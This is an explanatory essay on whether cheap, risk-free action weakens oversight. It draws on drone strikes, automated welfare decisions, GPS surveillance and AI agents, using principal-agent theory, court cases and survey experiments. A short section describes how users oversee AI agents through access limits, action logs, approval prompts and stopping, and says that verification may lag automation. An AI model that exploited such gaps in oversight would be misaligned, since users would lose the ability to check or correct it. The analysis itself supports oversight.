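# Does Cheap, Risk-Free Action Weaken Oversight? Drone Strikes, Automated Decisions and AI Agents

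## Who oversees whom, and why nobody can watch everything

Oversight means having a duty to check how someone else uses power and some ability to act on the findings. Legislatures oversee governments and armies, courts and ombudsmen oversee officials, managers oversee their staff, and people who hand tasks to software are supposed to oversee the software. They all see only a small part of what others do in their name. Burdens such as a soldier's death, a request for a larger budget, or a backlog that ties up an office have often helped them choose where to look. Automation can remove such burdens, which raises the question of whether scrutiny then weakens.

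Two American operations against one man illustrate the problem. Qasim al-Rimi led al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the network's branch in Yemen. On 29 January 2017 US commandos raided a compound there but did not find him. He was a target, according to a senior military official cited in KSL NewsRadio's *White House announces death of terror leader Qassim al-Rimi*, though the Pentagon later denied it. Three days after the raid, U.S. Central Command (2017), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, announced that the firefight had killed a Navy SEAL, William Owens, wounded three other service members and probably killed civilians, perhaps including children. Owens's father demanded an investigation, and members of Congress asked the Pentagon for briefings.

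In January 2020 the United States killed al-Rimi in what The Washington Times (2020) reported as a drone strike. The White House confirmed the death without giving the time or method, Scripps News noted in *White House Confirms Death Of Al-Qaeda Leader In Yemen*. Mike Rogers, the senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, applauded the operation in the committee's *Rogers Statement on al Qaeda Terrorist Leader Qasem al-Rimi Killing* (2020). A drone has no crew aboard, so no American risked death over the target.

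The raid and the strike are only an illustration, because they differed in more than own-side risk, the danger that an action brings to the people of the party that takes it. The raid failed to find al-Rimi and probably killed civilians, while the strike killed him. Owens was the first American to die in combat under the new president, who had been in office for nine days. Any of these facts could account for a difference in how people in Washington reacted.

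A government that sends a drone instead of soldiers avoids risking their lives, but it also gives up some knowledge of what it has done. When President Obama considered how to attack the compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden was thought to live, a drone strike was one of the options. *The President Considers*, from the 9/11 Memorial & Museum, explains that a strike might have killed whoever was inside without establishing whether bin Laden was among them, whereas a raid offered certainty and a chance to collect documents. *How It Went Down*, in Time, describes the raid as the choice with the highest reward and the highest risks.

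### Principals, agents and overseers

An overseer is a person or body with the duty and the power to check what another does. Most oversight involves what economists and political scientists call a principal–agent relation, in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, who sees only part of what the agent does. *Abdication or Delegation?*, by the political scientist Mathew McCubbins, gives the example of a patient who relies on a doctor, who may pass some of the work to a specialist. The principal delegates to gain the agent's expertise, but bears agency losses and agency costs. Agency losses are the harm from choices the principal would not have made. Agency costs are the agent's pay and the time and money spent on supervision.

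A principal who watches an agent more closely loses less to the agent's bad choices but spends more on watching. If the principal put as much effort into checking every act as it would take to perform it, delegating would bring little benefit. Delegating therefore means that even a conscientious overseer won't see everything the agent does.

McCubbins names three conditions that together produce agency losses. First, the agent can act without asking first, so the principal can only respond afterward. Second, their interests differ. Third, the principal lacks an effective way to overturn the agent's choice, often because it lacks the expertise to judge the agent's work. Congress has a further difficulty because it can reverse an agency only by passing a law, which requires both chambers and usually the president. An agency with the support of any one of these three can often keep its decision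 in place.

Not every overseer is a principal. A court, for example, can annul a welfare office's decision without having delegated anything to that office. But all overseers need enough information to judge an activity and the means to change how it is carried out. *'Congress Perhaps?'* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out these two requirements.

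### Police patrols and fire alarms

A legislature with a few hundred members can't read every decision its government takes. The standard account of how it can still supervise the government is McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), which distinguishes two methods of oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of Congress and their aides, still uses the distinction.

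In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, whether or not anyone has complained. It hopes to find violations of its goals and to discourage further ones by being seen to look. The manual's example is the annual budget hearings, where appropriations subcommittees question agency heads about performance and plans.

In fire-alarm oversight, Congress acts when an affected person, a group or a journalist raises a complaint. Congress first has to set up rules that let outsiders see what an agency is doing, object to it and seek a remedy. McCubbins counts the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 among these rules. It requires agencies to announce that they are considering an issue, take comments, and connect their decision to the evidence, and an interested party can call on a member of Congress at any point in that process. The manual's example is from 2014, when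 CNN and an inspector general, an auditor inside the Department of Veterans Affairs, reported long waits for care at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of patients on the waiting lists. Congress investigated and passed a law. The inspector general's part also suggests that the two methods mix in practice, since routine auditors can raise an alarm too.

McCubbins gives several reasons why politicians prefer alarms. With alarms, politicians spend little time looking for problems. The problems that reach them matter to constituents, or nobody would have complained, so a member who fixes one can claim credit. A patrol may find a violation that no voter cares about, and fixing it takes the same effort but earns no credit. McCubbins also thinks alarms secure better compliance, because they direct penalties and rewards at a known problem.

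That last claim depends heavily on who can complain. An alarm works only if somebody knows of the harm, can report it, and can get a hearing. McCubbins partly concedes this, noting that members of Congress suffer no political damage when scattered, unorganised groups fail to take part, even where those groups have interests at stake. So the system can work well for legislators while leaving some harms unreported.

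Congress may still patrol even if it prefers to rely on alarms. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) uses new data on congressional activity and concludes that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. The analysis is exploratory, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that nobody was looking just because there were no famous hearings.

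A complaint is one kind of attention trigger, an event or cost that leads an overseer to examine something it would otherwise have overlooked. Triggers can also occur without a complaint. On 4 November 1791, a coalition of American Indian tribes defeated General Arthur St. Clair's troops near what is now the border of Ohio and Indiana. The defeat was followed by what the Congressional Research Service says is generally considered the first formal congressional investigation of the executive. The House of Representatives set up a special committee, called on St. Clair and the secretary of war to testify, and asked for documents, which President Washington decided to hand over. Whether costs in general draw attention in this way is a separate and contested question.

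### Congress and the use of force

Congress has more tools than any other overseer considered here. Its committees hold hearings and can compel testimony by subpoena. It sets budgets and can forbid spending for a given purpose. It votes on laws and requires agencies to report, some every year and others only when a particular event occurs. It draws on auditors such as the Government Accountability Office, which since 1990 has kept a list of government operations at high risk of waste, fraud or mismanagement.

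An armed drone is an aircraft that carries missiles or bombs and has no crew aboard. Its pilots fly it from a control room that may be on another continent. It can circle over a place for hours, gathering intelligence before anyone decides to fire. In the American campaigns people chose the targets, and calling an aircraft a "drone" does not imply that a computer does so.

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 in response to the Vietnam War. It requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of entering hostilities, and to end within 60 days any that Congress has not authorised. Members can also force a vote on ending such action even when the leaders of their chamber object, as the Miami Herald's *Explainer-Congress has backed Iran war powers resolutions. Now what?* (2026) describes in connection with the war on Iran. The 60-day limit depends on the word "hostilities",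 which the law does not define, and presidents and legislators have argued over its meaning. If the president vetoes a resolution to stop the fighting, Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto. In McCubbins's terms, a principal (Congress) without those majorities needs the consent of its agent (the president) to overrule that agent.

Congress can permit the president to use force by passing an authorization for use of military force (AUMF), and the 60-day limit does not apply to operations that the AUMF covers. The 2001 AUMF allows force against those who planned, committed or aided the attacks of 11 September 2001, and against those who harboured them. It has no end date and names no country. Presidents have relied on it for operations in countries far from Afghanistan and against groups that emerged later, such as the Islamic State. CNAS considers the legal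 argument for doing so weaker with each passing year.

### Courts, ombudsmen, managers and users

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, either alone or with only nominal human approval. Examples are a program stopping a welfare payment or rejecting an insurance claim, and a clerk signing hundreds of the program's recommendations without reading the files. Courts can annul such decisions and order the agency or company to reconsider, but only when somebody sues. An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies, generally for free, and can usually recommend a remedy but not impose one. Some ombudsmen may also open their own inquiries. Both institutions rely on fire alarms, courts almost entirely. Managers inside the organisation can patrol by sampling files and comparing error rates between offices, and they can switch the program off.

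An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions, such as searching files, running commands, sending messages or making purchases, with little or no human approval of each one. Its overseers are the user who assigned the task and, in a company, the manager who answers for the result. They can limit the agent's access, read the record of its actions afterwards, or stop it. They can also use approval prompts, which require a person's permission before the agent takes its next action. A prompt lets the overseer veto an action beforehand, which Congress can seldom do with a military strike. But answering prompts at every step takes up the time that the overseer delegated the task to save.

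Calling software an "agent" can mislead, because in principal–agent theory the problem starts with an agent whose interests differ from the principal's. Software may do something its user didn't want because of a vague instruction or an error, but the user has much the same problem finding out about it.

### Frequency, scrutiny and quality

Discussions of cheap or riskless action often conflate three things: how often someone acts, how closely an overseer examines the action, and how good the resulting decisions are. American drone strikes illustrate the difference. In 2016 the US government counted 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015 and estimated that they killed between 64 and 116 noncombatants. CNAS reports estimates by nongovernmental organisations that range from 200 to more than 900. The number of strikes measures frequency, while the disputed number of deaths bears on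 quality. Neither measures scrutiny, which would require knowing who in Congress received what information, what they asked, and whether anything changed as a result.

Selin quotes an older observation by the political scientist Bert Rockman that oversight "varies in incidence, form, and quality". It also matters whether one counts the total number of checks or the share of actions checked. Suppose that inspectors review 200 randomly chosen decisions a year in an office that makes 2,000, or one in ten. Software then raises the output to 200,000 decisions a year, and the inspectors still review 200, or one in a thousand. If 5 per cent of decisions are wrong in both years, the inspectors find about ten errors each year and can estimate the error rate about equally well. But they miss about 90 wrong decisions in the first year and about 9,990 in the second. The reviews can still reveal that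 something is wrong with the system, but they now offer almost no help to any one person it has wronged.

The quality of decisions can change independently of both. A drone crew that nobody is shooting at may have time to identify a target properly, and a program may apply a rule more evenly than tired clerks do. Close scrutiny may come too late to improve the decision that prompted it, as with any inquiry into a raid that went wrong, but it can still affect later decisions. McCubbins points out that officials who expect a reaction from Congress tend to adjust their behavior beforehand, and Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave.

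This makes a fall in scrutiny hard to interpret. If committees hold fewer hearings after a government switches from raids to drones, their members may have stopped paying attention to something that deserved it, or they may have had less to ask about because less went wrong. Telling these apart requires evidence about the decisions themselves, which is likely to be scarce where overseers have stopped looking.

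## How costs can make an overseer pay attention

The idea that cheap action weakens oversight combines several claims, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others. In order, they are:

1. Overseers examine a small share of the actions they answer for, and choose which ones by signals such as complaints, losses and requests for money.
2. Many of these signals are by-products of what an action costs the party that takes it.
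3. Automation removes those costs faster than it removes harm to other people.
4. Nothing else takes the place of the lost signals.

If all four hold, overseers look into a smaller share of harmful actions than they used to, though they may still look into more actions in total. "Cost" here covers money, staff time and risk to one's own side.

### Four routes from cost to attention

People take an action less often when its price is high. A police force that can afford to follow only three people at a time has to choose among its suspects, and Tokson (2020), in *The Emerging Principles of Fourth Amendment Privacy*, argues that a force short of money will tend to pick the most promising investigations. The high price also discourages the police from following people on a hunch. It keeps the number of cases low enough for an overseer with limited time to examine a fair share of them, though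 it doesn't draw attention to any particular case.

An overseer may also pay attention because the people harmed can complain. After the 2017 raid in Yemen, William Owens's father could demand an investigation and expect officials in Washington to listen. The families of the civilians who probably died in the same raid had no member of Congress to call. Cheap surveillance can shift the burden toward people who are less able to complain. Tokson cites evidence from England that a substantial portion of the interventions prompted by video cameras involved moving homeless people or groups of teenagers out of commercial areas when no crime had taken place.

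Someone who lacks the resources to act has to ask for them. A police chief who wants fifty more officers for surveillance must tell the city council what those officers will do. According to Tokson, larger expenses are more likely to come before someone who answers to voters, and the police are more likely to have to justify them.

When an action requires many people, any of them can object. If the police ask a phone company where a customer is, the employee who handles the request may notice that the paperwork is missing and refuse. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) noted that phone companies were automating this work through self-service web portals. A portal can check that an officer has filled in every field, but not whether the officer has a good reason for asking.

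Automation does not necessarily remove all these ways of getting an overseer's attention at once. A government that replaces clerks with software may still have to ask the legislature to pay for it, but it asks once for the whole system instead of asking again for every additional thousand decisions.

### A worked example

Suppose an office takes 1,000 actions a year. Two per cent are harmful, and half of those raise an alarm, so 10 of 20 harms are discovered. The office then automates and takes 100,000 actions a year. Only 1 per cent are harmful, but the people affected seldom know whom to blame and no employee handles the individual cases, so only 2 per cent of the harms raise an alarm. Now 20 of 1,000 harms are discovered. The last column of the table changes one assumption.

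| | Before | After | After, if 60% of harms raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful actions | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harms that come to light | 10 | 20 | 600 |
| Share of harm seen | 50% | 2% | 60% |
| Harms nobody sees | 10 | 980 | 400 |

After automation, the error rate has halved and the number of alarms has doubled, but the share of harm seen has fallen from 50 to 2 per cent. Alarms have gone from one for every 100 actions to one for every 5,000, so an overseer who judged safety by alarms per action would think the office was fifty times safer when it is only twice as safe.

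The share of harm an overseer sees equals the alarm rate, however many actions or errors there are. The result therefore reverses if automation makes people more likely to complain. If the law required the software to notify everyone it affects and explain how to appeal, 60 per cent of harms might raise an alarm, and the overseer would learn of a larger share than before. Volume would still be a problem, because an overseer used to 10 complaints a year would receive 600. If the overseer could look into only 20 of them, it would be back to seeing 2 per cent of the harm.

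The example treats each harm as separate, which is more accurate for clerks than for software. If one faulty rule caused all 1,000 harms, a single well-investigated complaint could expose them all, but only if someone treated it as evidence about the rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged income figures to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients, ran for years despite many complaints.

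### What it costs to follow a car

The clearest measurements of how far automation can cut the cost of an action come from police surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a judge's warrant to search for evidence of a crime. Courts decide whether a method counts as a search largely by asking whether it violates a "reasonable expectation of privacy".

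In *United States v. Jones* (2012), government agents had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and monitored it for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices called this a search but disagreed about why, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* explains. The majority relied on the physical attachment of the tracker, while Justice Samuel Alito relied on the length of the monitoring. Justice Sonia Sotomayor accepted both grounds.

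Before computers, Alito wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, which only an unusually important investigation could have justified. Sotomayor feared that cheap tracking would escape two ordinary checks on the police, "limited police resources and community hostility".

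Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani calculated the costs. An FBI agent's pay and benefits came to about $50 per working hour. Following a car without being noticed takes about five agents in five cars, one for each direction the driver might turn and one to move ahead. Each car costs $5 an hour to run, so the total is $275 an hour. Two agents can install a GPS device in an hour and remove it in another. With a monthly fee of about $40, the device costs $240 whether it stays on the car for a day or four weeks. An older device, the radio beeper, sends a signal that two agents in a car have to follow.

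| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper and one car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

These are marginal costs, the extra expense of one more investigation. They leave out the cost of buying equipment and the time officers spend going through the data, so they understate the cost of a useful result.

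GPS devices still let the FBI track more people at once than its agents could have followed by car. At the time of the *Jones* ruling, the bureau had 3,000 devices in use. Following that many people by car would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 it employed, even if all of them had worked on nothing else around the clock. The FBI would have had to ask Congress for thousands more agents, and Congress could have asked why it needed them.

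This is good evidence that the cost fell and that the police used the cheaper method heavily. But it doesn't measure scrutiny, because nobody counted how often a supervisor, judge or legislator examined a car chase in 1990 or a GPS file in 2010.

### The tenfold rule

Bankston and Soltani propose that courts treat a new tracking technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the previous technique. They build on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argues that people have "structural" privacy rights wherever an intrusion is too expensive to be practical. When technology removes that expense, the law can replace it with a new burden, such as a warrant requirement.

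The rule fits the cases it came from. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that using a beeper to follow a car on public roads was not a search. Using a beeper is only about two and a half times cheaper than following someone with five cars, while GPS tracking over four weeks is nearly 300 times cheaper than using a beeper.

Some of the rule's weaknesses come from its numbers. Bankston and Soltani concede that the factor of ten is "somewhat arbitrary". The saving also depends on how long the tracking lasts. Soltani, in *The Cost of Surveillance*, puts GPS at 28 times cheaper than a police tail, but that is for one day. Over 28 days it is 770 times cheaper. If courts compare each technique only with the one before, three successive fourfold savings would never trigger the rule, though together they would make tracking 64 times cheaper.

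A more serious difficulty is that the cost of surveillance doesn't always match how intrusive it is. The police can locate a phone with a "Stingray", a device that imitates a phone mast and picks up nearby phones. It needs two agents and a car, so it costs $105 an hour and passes the test, even though it collects data on bystanders. Tokson finds the same mismatch in the Supreme Court's decisions. The Court held that two cheap methods, shining a flashlight into a car and recording the numbers someone dials, were not searches, but that going through an office, which takes real effort, was. Tokson concludes that cost influences nearly all such cases, but that judges weigh it against how intimate the information is and how much of it the police collect.

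In *Ending the Zero-Sum Game*, Simmons (2013) objects to using cost to judge surveillance at all. Simmons sees cheaper policing as a benefit and argues that judges who count a technique's low cost against it are treating that benefit as a harm. Simmons grants that expense has a "channeling" function, since officers won't follow someone around the clock for a month without substantial evidence, but considers it too crude a guide to rely on. Cheaper surveillance doesn't necessarily become more widespread, and widespread surveillance isn't necessarily intrusive enough to require a warrant. Simmons therefore wants courts to examine the actual intrusion instead.

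The FBI's 3,000 devices are a partial answer to the point about spread, at least for GPS, but not to the point about intrusion. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome efficient policing and object only to a radical growth in police power without a new legal limit. That reply is about power and who checks it, so it would hold even if the tenfold rule failed as a measure of privacy.

### Where the argument could fail

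Automation may lower the cost of checking as well as the cost of acting. Software can record every step it takes, and a second program can read every record, so an overseer no longer has to rely on signals to choose a few cases to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that checking will keep up. In its model, computing power and accumulated knowledge drive down the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce experts and on how long mistakes take to show. Organisations then deploy work that nobody has verified. This is a theoretical prediction, and programs that check other programs could prove it wrong. Testing it requires data on the share of actions that a person or program examined before and after an organisation automated, and on the number of flagged cases on which a person acted.

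Many of the signals that prompt oversight have little to do with the actor's costs. The 2014 inquiry into veterans' hospitals, for example, began with reports of harm to patients, and making veterans wait had not put the hospitals' staff in danger. If most oversight begins this way, removing the actor's costs will change little. A researcher could test this by taking a large sample of official inquiries and recording what set off each one: an own-side death, a budget request, an objection from staff, a victim's complaint, a news report or a routine audit. The argument that removing the actor's costs weakens oversight holds only if the first three account for a good part of the total.

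Automation might also reduce harm as fast as it reduces effort. Simmons gives the example of drug-sniffing dogs, citing estimates that a dog's signal is right only 26 to 44 per cent of the time. Even so, officers with a dog search by hand only the cars it picks out, which is less intrusive than searching them all. But this gain can disappear if officers check more cars because checking is easier. An officer who would have searched ten cars may now walk the dog past a thousand, and if it signals at 2 per cent of them, twenty drivers have their cars searched. The net effect depends on total harm, which should be measured by auditing randomly chosen cases, since complaints may have stopped working. Whether people act more often when acting becomes safer for them is a separate empirical question, and the answer is disputed for military force.

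The best-documented objection is to the claim that nothing replaces the lost signals. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argues that when new facts upset the earlier balance, the Supreme Court regularly changes the scope of constitutional protection to restore it. *Jones* fits that pattern, as does *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Court held that the police conduct a search when they obtain a week of phone-location records. In both cases, the low cost of surveillance was itself a reason for judges to examine it more closely.

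The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) shows the strength and limits of this response. Police in Virginia used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over location data for every phone near a crime scene at a given time. The Court, with Alito dissenting, repeated the reasoning from *Jones* that long pursuits used to be "difficult and costly", and held that obtaining even two hours of such data is a search. But it left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

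Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Each one needed approval from a magistrate, who could object, yet the number grew more than elevenfold between 2018 and 2020. Legal approval did not limit these searches the way the expense of a surveillance team once limited pursuits. The ruling came ten years after the first warrant. By then Google, the only company known to respond to geofence warrants, had moved the data onto users' phones and told the Court that it could no longer comply.

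Google gave the police location data on 19 users and eventually named three, and prosecutors charged one, Okello Chatrie. He brought the case as a defendant, with a lawyer and a strong reason to challenge the evidence. The other 18 had no trial at which to object. Courts can replace a lost signal, but slowly, and mainly for people whom the government prosecutes. To judge this part of the argument in other fields, one would need to know how long a replacement took and how many affected people could use it.

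### Moral hazard, complacency and secrecy

Moral hazard is one of three better-known problems that resemble this one. It arises when people take more risks because somebody else will bear the loss, as when a fully insured driver parks carelessly. Moral hazard concerns the actor's incentives, whereas the argument here concerns what the overseer notices and could hold even if the actor's conduct stayed the same. If a general orders the same strikes with drones that he would have ordered with piloted aircraft, there is no moral hazard, but Congress may still ask fewer questions because no pilot can die. The two problems can also occur together.

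Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a machine to trust it too much. A complacent reviewer opens a case and approves it without proper thought, whereas the argument about costs concerns cases that nobody is prompted to open. The causes may overlap, though. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research on people who accept incorrect AI output, in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the cost of an error was more salient. So the visibility of a cost may affect both whether people start checking and how well they do it. The remedies still differ, because improving the review screen doesn't help when nobody opens the case.

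Secrecy means withholding information from an overseer who would otherwise have it. Inattention can occur even when all the information is available, for example in a log or an annual report that nobody reads. Publishing the records ends the secrecy but may not make anyone read them. In practice, an activity that uses few people or risks few lives is easier to keep secret, because it is hard to hide fifteen thousand agents or a military funeral. When such an activity is also classified, as many American drone strikes were, a lack of hearings could come from either secrecy or inattention.

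### Whose costs the overseer sees

An actor's costs are a poor guide to the harm it does, so losing them as a signal may weaken oversight less than the argument so far has assumed. A government's casualty lists, for example, record its own dead and not the people it has killed. Simmons makes a similar distinction for surveillance, where the police pay the administrative costs and the people they watch lose privacy. Tapping a telephone for thirty days is cheap for the police but very intrusive, more so than an expensive thirty-day watch on a house from the street. An overseer who decided what to inspect by how much the police spent would therefore check the stakeout and miss the wiretap.

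Cost helps an overseer choose which cases to examine only if costly actions are harmful more often than actions in general. In the office with 1,000 actions a year, 20 of them harmful, the overseer has time to examine 50. Fifty chosen at random will contain one harmful action on average. Choosing the 50 costliest instead raises that average to two if 4 per cent of them are harmful, but lowers it to 0.5 if only 1 per cent are.

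There is some reason to expect the lower figure. If high prices lead the police to pursue only their best-founded suspicions, as Tokson argues, then expensive operations will tend to be well justified, and an overseer drawn to them will mostly see the strongest cases. High prices would still do some good by preventing weaker cases from going ahead.

Harm that the actor suffers along with its victims is more useful to an overseer. A raid that goes badly can kill both soldiers and civilians, and an inquiry into the soldiers' deaths can extend to the civilians' deaths. When no soldiers are present, civilians or someone willing to report on their behalf must prompt any inquiry into the civilian deaths.

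## Does removing the risk make leaders readier to use force?

A president who sends a drone instead of commandos is using a safer kind of force, but no more of it than before. Drones have made a president readier to use force only if the president would have left the target alone without them. Much of the research on drones can't distinguish these two cases.

### Casualties and support for war

In *War, Presidents, and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller found that public support for a war falls as American military casualties mount. If the deaths themselves turn voters against a war, drones remove a constraint on leaders by preventing those deaths. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue in *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009) that support depends mainly on whether people expect the mission to succeed, and that Americans will tolerate casualties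 if they do. In that case, drones should do little to raise support for a war that voters think is hopeless.

In a passage quoted by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh, Peter Singer, who writes about military technology, warns that politicians who can avoid "the political consequences of the condolence letter" will stop treating war and peace as weighty matters. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, makes a narrower claim in Penn Today's *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict*. He writes that drones, because they put no pilot at risk, make some states, especially democracies, more likely to attack suspected militants.

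Both arguments depend on what leaders think voters will tolerate, and leaders may be wrong about that. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, review research finding that American officials, and several of the country's enemies, believed the public was far more averse to casualties than polls suggest. A president who believes this could feel freer to use force with drones, even if voters would have accepted a raid.

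Two losses in Bosnia in 1995 may have encouraged the belief that removing the risk makes leaders readier to use force. The American pilot Scott O'Grady was shot down and evaded capture for six days, and his rescue became a major media event. When the United States lost a Predator drone there that August, few people noticed. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is evidence against the belief, because it put large numbers of troops at risk and yet, according to Walsh and Schulzke, more than 70 per cent of Americans consistently favoured it.

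### What people approve of in surveys

Walsh and Schulzke tested the argument with invented news stories. All the participants read that al-Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and that the United States planned to attack them. One group read that drones would carry out the attack with no risk to American personnel. A second group read about crewed aircraft that the militants probably couldn't shoot down, and a third about paratroopers. They ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and again on 1,202 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

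Support was high for all three kinds of attack. In the representative sample, the odds of a respondent choosing the strongest endorsement, "definitely carry out attack", were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones. For example, if 40 per cent of the drone group had chosen that answer, about 32 per cent of the paratrooper group would have done so. There was no statistically significant difference between drones and crewed aircraft in either sample. Removing the pilot seems to matter little to the public when the pilot was already fairly safe.

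In a separate experiment, Walsh and Schulzke compared the choice of weapon with other features of an attack. Respondents chose between two plans that differed in several ways. Replacing ground troops with drones made a plan more attractive, but this effect was smaller than the increase from a good chance of success or the decrease from a high risk of civilian deaths. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could make the difference between support and opposition only where opinion is already closely divided.

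They also looked for moral hazard. If drones make force feel risk-free, people should be willing to use them even when diplomacy or another peaceful course would work. About 1,150 respondents read about an attack by drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops, along with an official's remark that the alternatives to force were likely, or unlikely, to work. Being told that the alternatives were likely to work reduced support for all three kinds of attack, by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. The drop was largest for ground troops, but people who read about drones also preferred to avoid force when they could.

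Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Ben FitzGerald found much larger effects in an experiment for CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017). They asked people to imagine that their country, or a close ally, was in a territorial dispute. The military proposed sending aircraft into the disputed area, where each had a 50 per cent chance of being shot down. Half the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. The samples were 259 Americans and 263 Indians from Mechanical Turk, and 656 people with an interest in security policy, nearly half of whom had served in the military.

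All three groups were significantly more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Almost 52 per cent of the Americans from Mechanical Turk approved of sending drones. In the published text, approval falls "by 10 percent" for crewed aircraft, but the authors probably meant *to* 10 per cent, because they call a 27-point gap on the next question "much smaller".

The different risks to pilots help reconcile the two sets of results. Walsh and Schulzke's pilots faced little risk because the enemy had no anti-aircraft weapons, while pilots in the CNAS scenario had an even chance of being shot down. Most American drone strikes have been against militants who pose little threat to any aircraft, which is closer to Walsh and Schulzke's scenario.

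Polls that ask people to choose between weapons can be misleading here, because someone can prefer a drone to a jet without wanting more strikes. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), also for CNAS, appears to be the survey in which respondents clearly favored drones, preferring crewed aircraft in only one of ten scenarios.

### What the word "drone" suggests

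These experiments all assume that the versions of a story differ only in the fact under test, a condition researchers call information equivalence. This assumption is easily violated. Someone who reads that the president has chosen drones may conclude that the area is too dangerous for soldiers, or that the target is especially important. If support then rises, that conclusion could be the cause, rather than the safety of the troops.

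McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated and extended Walsh's earlier work with Schulzke to address this problem. They were concerned that leaders may choose drones for exactly those conflicts in which ground troops would be in most danger, so people could infer something about the conflict from the choice of weapon. In three new experiments, they led respondents to believe that the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops were used. Support for the attack then no longer differed between the two.

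This finding seriously weakens the idea that soldiers' safety alone makes the public more willing to use force. The paratroopers were in more danger than the drone pilots, yet respondents were no less willing to send them. The finding does less to weaken the practical claim about presidents, whose choice of weapon isn't determined by the weather. If voters take the choice of a drone as a sign that a mission is well judged, a president who chooses one still gains some support, though not for the reason Singer gives.

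*The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* also casts doubt on safety as the main influence, using a survey experiment from March 2021. People's judgements of strikes depended on why a country used drones and who limited their use, as well as on the protection of soldiers. Strikes seemed more legitimate to them when other countries had a say. However, people can think a strike is legitimate without wanting it to happen.

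### Strikes before elections

*Strategic Drones* (Alfano, Clarr and colleagues, 2025) examines the timing of real attacks, whereas surveys record opinions about hypothetical ones. It uses records of American strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. Under President Obama, between 2009 and 2016, at least one drone strike took place in 76 per cent of weeks. The weekly probability of at least one strike was 35 percentage points higher in the five weeks up to and including a presidential or midterm election.

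The two figures can't be added, because the 35 points are a difference from what the model would otherwise predict for those weeks, given the season, the year, the economy and recent terrorist attacks. The measure also doesn't reflect how many strikes took place in a week. The table gives the main comparisons, with ranges calculated from Alfano and colleagues' standard errors.

| Type of strike | Share of weeks with a strike | Change before elections, in points | Approximate 95% range |
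|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, under Obama | 76% | +35 | +9 to +61 |
| Drone, under Trump (2017–2020) | 35% | +8 | −15 to +31 |
| Drone, not confirmed by the US, under Obama | 29% | −7 | −31 to +17 |
| Crewed aircraft, under Obama | 19% | −3 | −30 to +24 |

Only the first estimate is clearly different from zero. The ranges are wide because Obama's two terms contained only four national elections, and so about twenty pre-election weeks. The figures for Trump are compatible with a fall, no change, or a rise almost as large as the one under Obama.

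American elections fall on fixed dates, so anything else that happens every second October could produce the same pattern. Alfano and colleagues tried to rule this out using the weather. Drones strike less often when cloud hides the ground, and clouds over Yemen have nothing to do with American politics. According to leaked military documents, the president's approval for a strike expired after 60 days, and if forces had not carried out the strike by then, analysts had to build the case again.

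Suppose the president approves unusually many strikes in October of an election year. If the skies are clear, the military carries them out before the vote, and the number of strikes in November is normal. If October is cloudy, a backlog builds up, and the military has to carry out those strikes in November before the approvals run out. Strikes should then return to normal in December. Cloud in an ordinary October should not cause this rise in November, because there is no unusual backlog.

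The records fit this prediction. The probability of a strike rose by about 59 percentage points in the four weeks after an election when cloud had been unusually heavy eight weeks earlier. When it had not been, strikes returned to their usual level. Cloud also seems to have moved strikes from one country to another. Before elections, a strike in any one of the four countries became about 18.5 percentage points more likely for each standard deviation of extra cloud over the other three. During the rest of the year, cloud elsewhere made no difference.

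The weather test is good evidence that approvals accumulated before elections, but it doesn't show why the president gave them. Two other findings support a political motive: Obama was more likely to mention drone strikes in speeches the week after they happened if an election was near, and unacknowledged strikes did not increase before elections. Alfano and colleagues also controlled for attacks in the following twelve weeks, in case militants timed them to American elections, and the result hardly changed.

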